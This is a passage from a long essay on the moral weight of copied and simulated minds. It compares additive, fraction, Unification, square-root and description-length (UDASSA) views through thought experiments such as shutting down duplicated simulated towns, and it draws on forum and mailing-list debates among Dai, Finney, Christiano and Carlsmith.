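Rejecting the first claim leads to quantum suicide, and Roko rejected the second. Rejecting the third makes our values look arbitrary, though Dai suggested that this might not be serious if human values are complicated anyway. Roko added that many commenters seemed to think instead that people don't value copies in other branches for their own sake but expect to become them. If so, we can't infer anything about the town from our concern about branches, because a resident on one of the ten machines can't expect to become her copy on one of the other 990.

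### A billion simulations and one torture chamber

In January 2013, a contributor to the same forum posted a draft that followed the fraction view to a conclusion the contributor found repellent. The argument has five steps:

1. Alice cares only about eating cake. Omega offers to toss a fair coin and give her three cakes if it lands heads or take one away if it lands tails. She gains one cake on average, so she accepts.
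2. Omega then offers to run one perfect simulation of Alice and give it three cakes, while the original gets nothing. Before any cake arrives, neither Alice can tell which one she is. Alice decides that this offer is equivalent to the coin toss and accepts again.
3. Bob cares about Alice's welfare. He would accept the coin toss on her behalf, so he accepts the simulation too.
4. People value one another's lives. If someone simulates a person a billion times, switching off one simulation is therefore equivalent to exposing that person to a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Torturing one is equivalent to a one-in-a-billion risk of torture. We often accept larger risks than these for modest benefits.
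5. Suppose someone simulates a whole society a trillion times, and then runs one more simulation in which somebody keeps a torture chamber. The people in that simulation are conscious and can beg for mercy, but they hardly matter.

The draft calls these people "e-zombies", short for ethical zombies. Its author recoiled from the idea, but admitted a willingness to accept an equally tiny chance of the same horrors for a similar reward, and asked readers to find the flaw.

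The argument goes wrong at the fourth step. If one person runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death, almost certainly nobody will die, but switching off one of a billion simulations certainly stops an instance. Alice's odds in the second step describe what she knows before the cake arrives, and they don't make the outcome any less definite. We can count the shutdown as a billionth of a death only if we assume that all billion instances together are worth one person. That assumption is the fraction view itself, and the draft gives no independent reason to believe it.

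One reader of the draft offered a parallel case in which someone threatens to torture one person, chosen at random from everyone alive in a very large universe. Even if there were only eight billion people, each person's risk would be one in eight billion, far lower than the risks they take on an ordinary day. Yet the victim's agony would be as bad as anyone else's. In the draft, the people who escape are copies of the victim, and a defender of the e-zombie argument has to explain why that makes the agony matter less.

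Another problem with the torture example is that the tortured instance is no longer an exact copy. None of the others is in pain, so the tortured instance has all the measure of that experience. If we apply the fraction view to experiences, its share is 1 and the pain counts in full. Its share is one in a billion only if we divide by everyone who has the same past as the victim, however different their lives are now. In a comment on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a reader proposed a compromise: two copies gradually come to count as separate people as they diverge, up to a cap. The cap keeps unusual people from counting for more than people who resemble their neighbors. Torture would presumably bring an instance to the cap very quickly.

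A painless shutdown needn't cause any divergence, so the draft's arithmetic still applies to it. If a simulated world of eight billion people runs a billion times, shutting down one run is as bad as eight deaths on the fraction view. If the world runs a trillion times, it is as bad as 0.008 of a death. On the additive view, it is as bad as eight billion deaths in both cases.

Even then, the fraction view doesn't favor those who benefit from the harm unless they come from outside the simulation. Another reader of the draft pointed out that a torturer who lives in the rare simulation has as little measure as the victims. If we divide the victims' pain by a billion, we also have to divide the torturer's pleasure by a billion, so the two compare as they would in a single world.

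### Lives that the act doesn't affect

The same reader objected that a billion pleasant worlds plus one more pleasant world must be better than a billion pleasant worlds plus a torture world. The billion worlds exist either way, so they shouldn't affect the choice. This objection appeals to separability, which Tarsney and Thomas define formally in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). Let X and Y be two possible populations and Z a third that exists in either case. A ranking is separable if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. In the town, X is the local residents living for another forty years, Y is the same residents stopping today, and Z is the residents on the other 990 machines. The additive view satisfies separability, but the fraction view, Unification and the square-root rule violate it.

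The best-known argument for separability is an objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. On that theory, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because a happy child might still lower the average. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) extends the objection to aliens in galaxies too distant to contact in a human lifetime, who seem as irrelevant to the decision as the Egyptians. Someone who agrees will find it odd that shutting down a population here could be less bad because its members also run on machines in another galaxy.

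But Tarsney and colleagues don't think the Egyptian case commits anyone to full separability. Someone who cares about equality within communities may think it matters whether a child would be much worse off than the neighbors, while still treating the Egyptians as irrelevant. So a defender of the fraction view can reply that being an exact copy is also a morally important relation. That reply needs an argument, because the usual examples involve people who trade with one another or live under the same government, whereas exact copies are never in contact.

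They mainly criticize a theory that averages welfare within each generation and then adds up the averages. They show that, under this theory, an outcome can be better even though it is worse for everyone. Suppose two people born in the first period have welfare 21 and 31, and one person born in the second has 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is lowered by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, and the total rises to 45.

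The fraction view has a similar structure, because it averages over each being's instances and then adds up the beings. If two exact copies each have a life worth 10, they count as one life worth 10. If we change both lives so that they are quite different from each other and worth 9 and 8, the total rises to 17. The view therefore implies that the world has improved, even though both instances are worse off. Requiring a large difference before copies count separately would stop trivial changes from having this effect, but not large ones. A defender could say that variety is worth a small loss to everyone, but the people who bear the loss may not accept this.

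Most of Tarsney and Thomas's paper is about what happens when Z is very large. They prove that many theories that violate separability then rank outcomes almost as separable theories do. Suppose a million people with an average welfare of 5 exist whatever we do. Adding one person with welfare 7 raises the average by about two millionths, adding two such people raises it by about four millionths, and adding one person with welfare 3 lowers it by about two millionths. An average utilitarian will therefore rank small additions almost as if she were subtracting 5 from each new person's welfare and adding up the results, which is what critical-level utilitarianism, a separable theory, does. Tarsney and Thomas argue that past humans, other animals and distant aliens could make the real Z large enough for this similarity to matter in practice.

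Their proofs cover theories that depend only on how many lives there are at each level of welfare, so they don't apply directly to rules that treat copies differently. But similar arithmetic applies to the square-root rule. In Dai's case, with no copies elsewhere, B is worth 10 per cent as much as A. With 50 safe copies elsewhere, B adds 74 per cent as much value as A, and with 10,000 it adds 99.75 per cent as much. The square-root rule therefore explains Dai's preference only if few other copies exist or if distant ones don't count.

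The square-root view converges with the additive view on gambles of this kind, but the two still assign different values to what is at stake. With 10,000 safe copies elsewhere, keeping one more is worth about 0.005 under the square-root rule, whereas saving someone who has no copies is worth 1. Trades between people with different numbers of copies therefore remain as lopsided as before. Unification doesn't approach the additive view, because a single safe copy reduces the value of every other copy to zero.

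### Copying someone before killing them

If copies elsewhere make a killing less bad, a murderer could make his act less bad by copying the victim first. Suppose a simulated woman has one instance, and he runs 999 exact copies of her on other machines before he destroys the original. The badness of the killing falls from 1 to 0.001 on the fraction view, to about 0.016 under the square-root rule, and to 0 under Unification. On the additive view, it stays at 1.

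Some people will accept the small figures. One commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines a teleporter that makes 50 copies of him at his destination as a precaution, then deletes 49 once the trip has succeeded. He doesn't think he would have died 49 times. But he chose to travel and the spare copies exist only briefly, whereas the murdered woman had no say in the copying and the original would have had decades more to live.

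Another reply separates how much value a killing destroys from how wrong it is. Two commenters discussed a person who is about to fall painfully into a black hole. One thought it would clearly be worth making a copy that escapes. The other agreed that the copy's continued life would have value, but said that anyone who pushed the original in would be just as responsible. Someone who holds the fraction view can likewise say that the murderer violated the woman's rights, regardless of the copies.

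The reply doesn't help when nobody violates a right. Suppose the original's machine is about to fail by accident, and a technician could prevent this with an hour's work. If somebody made 999 copies yesterday, the fraction view divides the value of that work by 1,000, even though the woman on the failing machine would lose exactly what she would have lost before the copies were made.

A third reply depends on when we do the averaging. A commenter imagines an AI at a movie theater. It can buy a ticket for 10 units of value and see a film worth 100, or pay 1,000 units to have the owner make ten thousand copies of it, show them all the film and then merge them. Adding up the copies' enjoyment gives a million units, so the second offer seems far better. The commenter thinks a sane AI would decline it, and suggests that before copying itself the AI should average over its future copies. The offer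 is then worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, compared with 90 for the ordinary ticket. Once the copies exist, though, each has its own interests and no longer averages them with anyone else's.

This reply blocks the murderer's trick, because he kills the woman after making the copies, when her interests already count in full. But the town's residents also have their copies already, so their interests count in full too. A defender who accepts this reply can use shares to decide whether making copies is worthwhile, but not to measure the harm of ending one.

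A later comment supports sharing for political reasons. If every copy had its own vote and moral weight, people could multiply their influence by buying hardware. The commenter proposes that everybody receive one vote and one unit of moral weight at birth, which any copies would have to divide or assign to a single copy. This is a sensible safeguard for votes, since a million new voters can take power away from everyone else. Protecting a million copies from being killed doesn't threaten others in the same way, unless running them uses resources that other people need.

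The additive view doesn't make the killing less bad, but it can make replacing people seem good. Another commenter imagines 100 copies who diverge when 90 of them have good luck and 10 have bad luck. If we only add up welfare, we should shut down the unlucky ones and replace them with duplicates of the lucky ones. Yet the bad luck might be no more than a speck of dust in the eye, and the unlucky ones might want to go on living. Critics of total utilitarianism raise the same problem about ordinary people, and its defenders can again appeal to rights. The fraction view has the additional problem that the existence of other copies reduces the loss from the killing.

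### One life against a billion instances

Suppose a fire threatens two computers, and an engineer can save only one. The first runs a person called Alice, who exists nowhere else. The second runs a billion of Bob's trillion instances. On the fraction view, losing the second computer destroys only 10^9/10^12, or 0.001, of Bob, while losing the first destroys all of Alice, so the engineer should save Alice. If Bob's instances have separate experiences, as Bostrom argued, that choice preserves one stream of experience and lets a billion end.

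The fraction view looks much better with small numbers. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines nine copies of Bob and one Alice, and eight of the ten must die. Most of us would spare Alice. The additive view gives no reason to, since the loss is 8 either way. On the fraction view, killing eight Bobs is a loss of 8/9, or about 0.89, while killing Alice and seven Bobs is a loss of 1 + 7/9, or about 1.78. The square-root rule also favors sparing Alice, with losses of 2 and about 2.59. If there are a trillion Bobs and the engineer must choose between Alice and a billion of them, the fraction view still favors saving Alice. Under the square-root rule, the loss of a billion Bobs is about 500, so the engineer should let Alice's computer burn.

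Defenders of the fraction view can point out that 999 billion Bobs will still be running after the fire. The same commenter compares copies of a mind to copies of a book and sees no reason why two copies of one book should matter twice as much as one copy of another. Somebody else asked whether Omega's civilization would gamble with the last 100 copies of an ancient text or keep one for certain. Dai answered that the organization in his story runs the simulations for the benefit of the people in them and has no interest in how our history turns out. A library needs only one copy of a text because readers want the information in it, but each Bob has a future of his own, which he loses even if the information survives.

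The comparison with books also suggests discounting lives that are similar but not identical. One commenter argued that the ten-billionth human may be worth less than the last spotted owl, because humans resemble one another. Others rejected this, and one asked whether we would choose the ten-billionth human by lottery. Dai replied that he had started with exact copies because intuitions about them are relatively clear. For people who merely resemble each other, he thought one could argue that the discount should be negligible even with a billion of them.

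A rule with two parts might handle both of the choices between Alice and Bob. One commenter values the existence of at least one copy of our universe and separately values the survival of his own. An impartial version could give each being a value of 1 for having any instance, plus a small amount for each instance, such as 0.01. In Dai's case, A is then worth 1.01 and B 0.02. Among the ten people, killing eight Bobs loses 0.08, whereas killing Alice and seven Bobs loses 1.08. In the fire, a billion Bobs are worth ten million and Alice 1.01, so the engineer should save the Bobs. But the rule still makes killing someone less bad if she is copied first, because the loss falls from 1.01 to 0.01. The 0.01 is also arbitrary, and a small enough figure would again favor saving Alice from the fire.

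### When the killer has copies too

In the cases so far, someone outside the copied population destroys particular instances. A murderer inside Dai's simulation is part of a program that runs in step on 100 sets of servers, so if he shoots his neighbor in one copy, he shoots her in all of them. Her loss is 100 on the additive view, 1 on the fraction view, 1 under Unification and 10 under the square-root rule. No instance of her remains, so the murderer can't claim that she lives on elsewhere.

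A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* says that if one copy committed suicide, all of them would, because they run the same algorithm, and contrasts this with deaths from disease or bullets. But exact copies also have the same inputs, so a virus or bullet inside the simulation would reach every copy. Only something outside the program, such as a power cut or the operator's switch, can end one copy and spare the others.

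Each of the 100 murderers might still argue that he caused only one death and that his copies are to blame for the other 99. On the fraction view, his own part would then be 0.01. This way of counting fits causal decision theory. But the murderer and his copies all run the same program, so he can't choose not to shoot while they shoot, and it makes more sense for him to think of himself as choosing for all of them. The reader who preferred B reasoned this way about Omega's offer and felt able to choose for every copy without coercing anyone, because they would all make the same choice.

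The operator may have copies too. Suppose a million duplicates of the whole company are scattered across the universe, each with 1,000 machines and an operator in charge of ten. If our operator counts only the machines under his own switch, he ends 10 of a billion instances of each resident, and on the fraction view the loss is 0.00000001. If all million operators think alike and flip the switch, they end ten million of the billion, and the loss is 0.01, the same as if ours were the only company. The duplicates reduce the loss only to the extent that their operators choose differently. If chance events in the operators' brains lead only 60 per cent of them to flip the switch, the residents lose 0.006 of their measure.

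## Weighting minds by how short a description picks them out, 1998 to 2022

Counting machines works for the operator's million duplicates but not in an infinite universe, where ten instances are a zero share of the total. The description-length measure avoids this problem by giving less weight to instances that take a longer program to pick out, so even infinitely many instances can have a finite total weight.

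Wei Dai first proposed this measure in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist. The programmer Hal Finney later explained it at more length. *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005) combines two ideas. The *universal distribution* assigns the weights, and under the *absolute self-selection assumption* you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw using those weights. People usually shorten the combination to UDASSA.

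Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in April 2011, according to *UDASSA*, a wiki page by Issa Rice. Dai commented on Christiano's post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that this had been his main approach until he gave it up, and Christiano added a note crediting him. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long critique in 2021.

### A world and an address

The weights come from a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Suppose we choose each bit of its input by tossing a coin. A particular program of n bits then has probability 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves that probability. The measure of a piece of data is the total probability that the machine will output it, and most of that probability comes from the shortest programs that output it.

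To give an observer-moment a measure, Finney supposes that somebody has recorded the brain activity behind it and encoded it as a string of bits. He thinks a program containing the whole string would take gigabytes at least, but he expects a much shorter program to first generate a world from its laws and starting conditions, then find the brain in that world and output the string. By his rough estimate, the second step could take fewer than 1,000 bits, about 300 of them to locate a brain-sized region in the visible universe.

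The address that locates a moment in a program's output has to count towards the program's length. Otherwise, a very short program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever would give every possible experience a large measure, because it eventually reaches the number that encodes any given moment. When the address is counted, this program adds almost nothing to a moment's measure, because picking the moment out of the list takes an address about as long as the number that encodes it.

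Suppose the shortest description of a world takes L bits, and the world has V places where a given experience could occur, all equally easy to find. Numbering V places takes log₂V bits, so a program that picks out one place has L + log₂V bits. Its weight is

2^(−(L + log₂V)) = 2^(−L) / V.

If the same experience occurs in N of the places, N different programs output it, and their probabilities add up:

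measure = N × 2^(−L) / V.

(The instructions for reading off a brain state also cost some bits, but they shrink every weight by the same factor.)

Exact copies therefore count, as Finney points out in *Summary of UDASSA*. Each of the simulated town's 1,000 machines adds 2^(−L)/V to its residents' measure, and switching off ten removes ten times that amount, whether or not the other 990 keep running. Because the formula divides by V, the same 1,000 machines would give the residents half the measure in a world twice as large. Doubling the number of machines too would restore the original measure.

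The formula assumes that the program finds an experience by numbering places. Carlsmith points out that it might instead draw at random from all the observers in the world. If the town's residents were the only observers, each resident would then have the same measure with ten machines as with 1,000, because adding machines would increase the resident's copies and the total number of observers in the same proportion. Each instance would hold a share of a fixed total, much as on the fraction view. So the theory supports the additive view only if the shortest addresses work by numbering places, and nobody has shown that they do.

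In an infinite universe, some places must have longer addresses, and so less weight, than others, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to more than 1. Christiano gives the example of a moment about 3.5 × 10^55 steps after some natural starting time, whose date alone takes roughly 185 bits to specify. The weights shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite, so ending every life on Earth would remove a definite, nonzero share of that total.

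Carlsmith reports that some people hope the theory will also make brains that form by chance in empty space count for very little. He compares these brains to a copy of *Hamlet* in a library of every possible book. If another copy stands on a pedestal, "the book on the pedestal" picks out the text in far fewer words than directions to the copy in the stacks. Similarly, an ordinary person on Earth would have more measure than a vast number of duplicates formed by chance, as long as a short description can pick out Earth.

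### Copies and branches

Finney distinguished copying a mind from splitting a world in another message to the list, *Re: Many worlds theory of immortality* (2005). Copying a mind inside a world doubles the mind's measure, since N goes from 1 to 2 while the description of the world stays at L bits. If a quantum coin toss splits the world instead, a program has to specify heads or tails, which takes one more bit. Each successor then has a measure of 2^(−L−1)/V, and the two together have the same measure as the original.

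Jesse Mazer asked Finney whose measure was the baseline for saying that a copied person's measure had doubled. If someone copied a whole planet, no inhabitant's measure would increase relative to any other's. Finney replied that nobody is likely to copy a planet, but that the moments after the copying would still have more measure than the moments before it. This comparison over time matters for ending a population, because destroying one of two identical planets halves every inhabitant's measure without changing it relative to their neighbors'.

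The operator can remove half of the residents' measure either by switching off half of the machines for certain or by using a quantum coin to switch off all of them in branches that carry half the total weight.

Finney saw a serious difficulty in extending this to real quantum branches. If the world splits every nanosecond or faster, the address of one branch may be longer than a complete description of the brain in it. Christiano answered by letting the program choose a branch at random, with probabilities equal to the branch weights, and treating the random input as the address. Many inputs lead to branches that contain the same experience, so their weights add up and no program has to single out one branch. But Christiano put the branch weights into the program because they fit what physicists observe, so the theory reproduces them without explaining why they are the right ones.

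### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano's favorite argument for the theory concerns a computer two atoms thick that simulates a person. Someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation.

If the thick computer had less weight than the two thin ones combined, dividing it would have moral value, and we would have to say when that value appears. It might appear when the layers stop touching, but each layer might already have been able to run on its own. And if two thin computers periodically compare outputs and destroy themselves when the outputs differ, it isn't clear whether they become one computer again. Christiano knows of no way to answer such questions without very counterintuitive results.

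These questions don't arise under UDASSA. A program can find the simulated person by pointing to either the upper or the lower layer of the thick computer, and both addresses are equally long. The person still has two addresses after the computer is divided into two thin ones, so the division doesn't change the person's weight. Bostrom considered a similar case, a computer made of split wires, and concluded instead that inserting the insulation creates a second experience.

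A drawback of this answer is that thickness itself counts. A simulation on the thick computer has twice the measure of the same simulation on a thin one, even if nobody ever splits the thick one. Finney had already noticed that size and speed would matter in general. A large brain is easier to find than a small one because it fills more space, and a slow thought is easier to find than a quick one because it takes more time. If a person moves to a computer with a millionth of the volume that runs a thousand times as fast, locating each moment of their life takes about 30 more bits, and each moment has about a billionth of its former measure. Finney tentatively accepted this and remarked that uploading to a tiny, fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying.

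Dai put the difficulty to Christiano as a choice. A person living in a simulation on the thick computer can either move to a thin one or let a coin toss decide whether the simulation ends. Both options halve the person's expected measure, so if measure is all that matters, they should be indifferent. But if they move, they will notice no difference and live through every remaining day, whereas the coin toss may kill them.

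The same problem arises in the town example. Suppose the operator removes one of the two layers from each of the ten machines and leaves them running for the full forty years. By this measure, that is as bad as switching off five of the machines, although no resident loses a minute of life. Carlsmith adds that a simulated person ought to pay a lot to avoid having their wires thinned.

Another commenter asked Christiano why two addresses that differ in only a few bits should count for as much as two that differ completely. The commenter thought most people would prefer a world with many different people to one in which a single person runs on a very thick and inefficient computer. This is partly the dispute about whether exact copies have diminishing value. But the additive answer, that each copy counts in full, is harder to defend here, because it is much less obvious that there are two lives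 in two layers of one machine than in two machines in separate buildings, which can each run without the other.

One can keep the theory and give up the conclusion about thickness by changing how the program locates the computer. The program might locate it once, early on, and then follow it through time. If the computer later loses a layer, the same instructions still follow it, so its measure barely changes. If it divides into two computers, the program has to specify which one to follow, so the measure divides between them. Copying wouldn't increase measure under this scheme either, which removes Finney's contrast between copying a mind and splitting a world.

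Carlsmith asks why anyone should assume that ease of finding is proportional to the number of atoms. A program might search through computers or causal structures instead, and then a thick wire would be no easier to find than a thin one. He also doubts that the alternative, that the second experience begins at no exact moment, is as bad as Christiano thinks. It makes something important vague, but philosophers tolerate vagueness about many important things.

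### From expecting to caring

Finney's basic principle is that you are more likely to be something with a high measure. This principle is about where people should expect to find themselves, and doesn't by itself establish how bad it would be to kill someone whose measure is low. Moral weight also can't depend on measure alone. The number 3 has a very short description and so a very high measure, but it has no welfare, so its welfare multiplied by its measure is zero.

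Christiano had a practical reason for moving from what to expect to what to choose. He says human preferences already cover gambles but give little guidance about universes that contain several people one cares about. When he imagines being copied, he can only think of it as a 50 per cent chance of remaining himself and a 50 per cent chance of becoming the copy. If one probability distribution covered all experiences, he could compare whole universes as he compares gambles, weighting each person by the probability of being that person.

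Dai objected that UDASSA doesn't supply that kind of gamble. If someone copies you today and then copies the copy tomorrow, the theory assigns a measure to each observer-moment, but it doesn't determine whether your probability now of ending up as the original is 1/2 or 1/3. It doesn't connect these moments to one another, whereas an ordinary gamble is about what will happen to the person who takes it.

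In 2007, Dai explained to the mailing list why he had moved away from the theory. In the thought experiment of *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, your mind is running on a computer, and your captor rolls a ten-sided die. You can win support for your surviving family by guessing correctly whether it landed on 0. If it did, the captor makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer, and all 91 run in step and give the same answer. The copies in the 0 outcome have a total weight of 0.1 × 91 = 9.1, compared with 0.9 for the single instance in the other outcomes. Each instance should therefore be 91 per cent confident that the die landed on 0. But answering "0" helps the family only one time in ten, while answering "not 0" helps nine times in ten. Dai concluded that he cares about the measure of outcomes and not about how many copies of himself see them.

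Finney replied by replacing the copies with 91 different people. Each would still find it compelling that they were probably in the larger group, and would still answer "not 0" for the sake of the family. He concluded that the experiment doesn't refute the 91 per cent. He may be right, but if so, the probability of being someone and the weight that person's view of the world should have in a decision are different numbers, and we need a separate reason to use one in place of the other.

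Carlsmith doubts that the weights are even good guides to expectation. Suppose God wakes you once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The number 2 takes one more binary digit to write than the number 1, and on the computer in his example each extra symbol divides the weight by three. By these weights, you should be 75 per cent confident that you are in Room 1. Each time you wake, you are offered a bet that wins you $30 if you are in Room 1 and loses you $70 if you are in Room 2. At 75 per cent confidence the bet is worth $5 on average, so you accept it both times and are certain to lose $40 overall. Carlsmith says he doesn't expect to walk out and find himself in Room 1 three times out of four.

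Dai had asked Christiano whether the measure is how much an observer-moment exists or only how much we care about it. If it is how much someone exists, Price's challenge to branch weights applies again, because a person in a hard-to-find place is as certain to exist as anyone else. If it is only how much we care, Dai saw no reason why our concern should follow the simplest possible rule, since human values are complicated and we could make an exception for thin computers. Carlsmith finds the second reading coherent but ethically dubious. It would allow someone to give a lollipop to the man in Room 1 instead of saving the arm of an identical man in Room 100, which he compares to caring less about people because of their hair color.

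The theory also gives some people no weight. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney credits Dai with a challenge about devices that could solve the halting problem, that is, decide whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives such a device a probability of zero. Finney thought this was a reason to hesitate before making the distribution the foundation of everything, unless we are absolutely certain that these devices can't exist. If the distribution were used as a moral rule, torturing everybody in a world that had such a device as an essential part would not matter.

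### The minds in a coffee mug

The best reason to give description length some moral role is that ordinary objects might otherwise be full of minds. The atoms in a coffee mug pass through enormously many states each second. With a suitable dictionary, someone could translate any sequence of those states into the steps of any computation, including one that simulates a person in agony. Finney considered the same puzzle about the vibrations in a crystal. If all these patterns counted in full, each mug would contain more suffering than all of human history, and nothing we do to living people would make a noticeable difference to the total.

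Description length explains why a person found in a mug, by using a dictionary that translates the mug's physical states into a life, has almost no weight. The mug has no real connection to that life, so the dictionary would have to contain all of it, and a program that found the person would be gigabytes long. Finney estimated that finding a living brain takes fewer than 1,000 bits. The person in the mug therefore has less weight than the living brain by a factor of 2 to the power of several billion.

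This shows only that we should ignore patterns when the instructions for finding them already contain the pattern. A cutoff would be enough to do that, giving full weight to any mind whose address is much shorter than a description of the mind itself and no weight to the rest. All the town's residents would then count equally, including those on thin computers. A cutoff would bring back the sharp boundaries that Christiano wanted to avoid, but the mug example gives no reason to think that a mind with a 310-bit address matters a thousand times less than one with a 300-bit address.

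Rice's wiki page considers a computer that simulates a mind entirely in encrypted form, an idea that comes from Andy Drucker by way of Scott Aaronson. The key is in another galaxy, and without it the computer seems to be shuffling meaningless strings. The page suggests that the mind still exists as long as a short program can find the key, but that it loses weight for every extra bit the program needs to locate the key as well as the computer. If finding the key takes another 300 bits, the mind's weight falls by a factor of 2^300, which would make it negligible next to that of an unencrypted mind. Moving the key into the same room would restore most of the weight without changing any step of the computation.

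### Adding up weighted welfare

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) named the moral version of the theory *simplicity-weighted utilitarianism*. He had heard people in the San Francisco Bay Area discuss it but couldn't find it written up. The theory multiplies the welfare at each location by the location's weight and adds up the results. Its supporters hope this will give every infinite world a finite value, so that we can compare them.

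He illustrates it with an endless row of rooms that have binary numbers on their doors. One set of weights that adds up to exactly 1 gives a room with a k-digit number a weight of 2^(−(2k−1)):

| Rooms | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

If everyone in the row has a welfare of 1, the total is 1, and if everyone has a welfare of 2, the total is 2, so the second case counts as better. Ordinary addition would give infinity in both cases.

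But the infinities return if welfare can rise without limit. If the person in Room 1 has a welfare of 2, those in Rooms 2 and 3 have 8 each, those in Rooms 4 to 7 have 32 each, and so on, then each person contributes exactly 1 and the total is infinite. Multiplying everybody's welfare by a million would leave the total infinite, so the change wouldn't count as an improvement under the rule. Carlsmith points out that this violates the principle that a change is for the better if it helps infinitely many people and harms nobody, a principle that is very hard to give up.

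One reply, which Carlsmith discussed with Christiano, is to apply the weights to momentary experiences instead of whole lives. A life can keep getting better by lasting longer, but there may be a limit to how good or bad a single moment can be. If no moment is better than +10 or worse than −10, the weighted total can't go outside that range. Alternatively, more intense experiences might take longer to describe, which would lower their weight. Carlsmith thinks this avoids the question instead of solving it, and he isn't confident anybody knows how much an experience can hold. Still, a limit on momentary experience isn't absurd for minds that run on finite brains or computers.

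The reply doesn't help with his other objection, that a person's importance depends on where they are. Suppose there is a happy person (+1) in Room 1, a miserable one (−1) in every room from Room 4 on, and no one in Rooms 2 and 3. The happy person contributes 1/2. The infinitely many miserable people together contribute only −1/4, because their rooms have a total weight of 1/4. Under the rule, this world is better than an empty one.

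The rule behaves strangely even in finite worlds. Moving one person from Room 4 to Room 1 multiplies their weight by 16. If only four people exist, all happy and living in Rooms 4 to 7, the world is worth 4/32, or 0.125. Moving them into Rooms 1 to 4 raises its value to about 0.78, although the rooms are the same inside and nobody is any happier. Carlsmith compares this with theories that measure value inside ever larger regions of space. Under those theories, pulling people closer together also matters, but only in infinite worlds.

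Weights that fall more slowly would give less dramatic numbers, but the weights must eventually become tiny if they cover infinitely many people and have a finite total. If the doors led to centuries instead of rooms, a person in the first century would have a weight of 1/2 and a person in the hundredth would have 1/8192. Many people who reject discounting the welfare of future generations would also reject this discount, even though it comes from a theory of programs.

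A commenter replied to Carlsmith that we already accept weights like these in ordinary decisions. In the commenter's example, you toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and you choose whether to suffer if this takes more than 100 tosses or if it takes fewer than 100. Everyone should choose the first, since the chance of needing more than 100 tosses is 2^(−100). If we counted outcomes without weighting them, we would choose the second, because infinitely many outcomes involve more than 100 tosses and only 99 involve fewer. The commenter thinks Carlsmith makes the same mistake when he counts the miserable people in the high-numbered rooms.

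Price's objection to branch weights applies here too, since only one sequence of tosses will happen, whereas all the people in the rooms exist. But the commenter also argues that we can't count people until we decide what makes them different people. If the rooms contain exact copies, a supporter of Unification would say there is only one miserable experience, however long the row is. Another commenter similarly sees no difference between an infinite row of identical people and a single person in a space that loops back on itself. The reply works better for rows of copies than for rows of strangers, but simplicity weighting treats both the same.

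### Which computer?

All these figures depend on the computer that runs the programs. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and a program that is short on one can be long on another. Finney notes in his summary that the weights on any two machines differ by no more than a constant factor. If a program of c bits lets the first machine simulate the second, every program for the second will work on the first with c bits added, so switching from the second to the first cannot lower any weight by more than a factor of 2^c.

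This is reassuring for predictions, because two people who start with different machines will gradually come to agree as they make more observations. But no observation will correct a moral weight, and the constant can be huge. If c is 100, one machine can give a person 10^30 times as much weight as another does.

A small change to the machine can reverse a verdict. If a machine swaps the codes for Room 1 and Room 4 and leaves the rest alone, the happy person in Room 1 has a weight of 1/32, and the miserable people from Room 4 on have a combined weight of 23/32. The world's value falls from +0.25 to about −0.69. Nobody has suggested why one of these machines should be the right one for ethics.

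Carlsmith adds that we don't know the weights even after choosing a machine. No program can compute them exactly, and people who discuss the theory tend to assume that the shortest address uses coordinates, atoms or observers, depending on what they hope to prove. He also isn't sure that the shortest program contains a separate address, since describing the world and the observer together might take fewer bits. Christiano told Carlsmith that he doesn't straightforwardly endorse dividing the program into a world and an address.

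### Two identical towns

Suppose only two machines are still running the simulated town. One is beside a landmark that a program can describe very briefly, and the other is in a remote place whose description is ten bits longer. The two simulations are identical. Ten bits make a factor of 1,024, so if we set the remote town's measure at 1, the landmark town's is 1,024. The table shows the loss under each of the four rules from ending one town while the other continues, using description-length measure.

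| Rule | End the landmark town | End the remote town |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1,024 | 1 |
| Fraction | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Unification | 0 | 0 |
| Diminishing (square root) | about 31.0 | about 0.016 |

The difference doesn't matter under unification, but ending the landmark town is far worse under the other three rules. Under the square-root rule, the gap even grows from a factor of 1,024 to nearly 2,000.

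As with the unreliable machines, the additive loss from ending the remote town doesn't depend on the landmark town, whereas the fraction loss would rise from 0.001 to 1 if the landmark town had never existed. Under the additive view, the excuse for ending the remote town is instead that its residents never mattered much.

That excuse depends on facts unrelated to the residents. Rice's wiki page mentions the worry that people with a giant arrow pointing at them would count for more. Christiano accepted that a very easily described landmark would have this effect, but thought most landmarks wouldn't matter much, because even "supermassive black hole" takes a fair number of bits to define. A killer could then make his act less bad by demolishing the landmark first, much as the murderer in an earlier case did by copying his victim. The weighted sum passes the test of separability as long as all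 the addresses stay fixed, since other people's lives don't affect the ranking. But it lets landmarks affect the ranking, which seems no better than letting other people's lives affect it.

Since we can't work out the real weights, we might assign equal ones. Carlsmith considers this for anthropic questions, where we could give ten people the same weight if we don't know which of them has the shortest address. Suppose we likewise think the right machine is equally likely to favor either town by ten bits. Each town's expected weight is then (1,024 + 1)/2, or 512.5, so ending either one is equally bad. A famous landmark might make one town count slightly more, but the operator could mostly go back to counting machines. This works for two towns or a thousand, but not for infinitely many, because equal weights then add up to infinity again.

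## Branching worlds, exact copies and merging minds, 2020 to 2026

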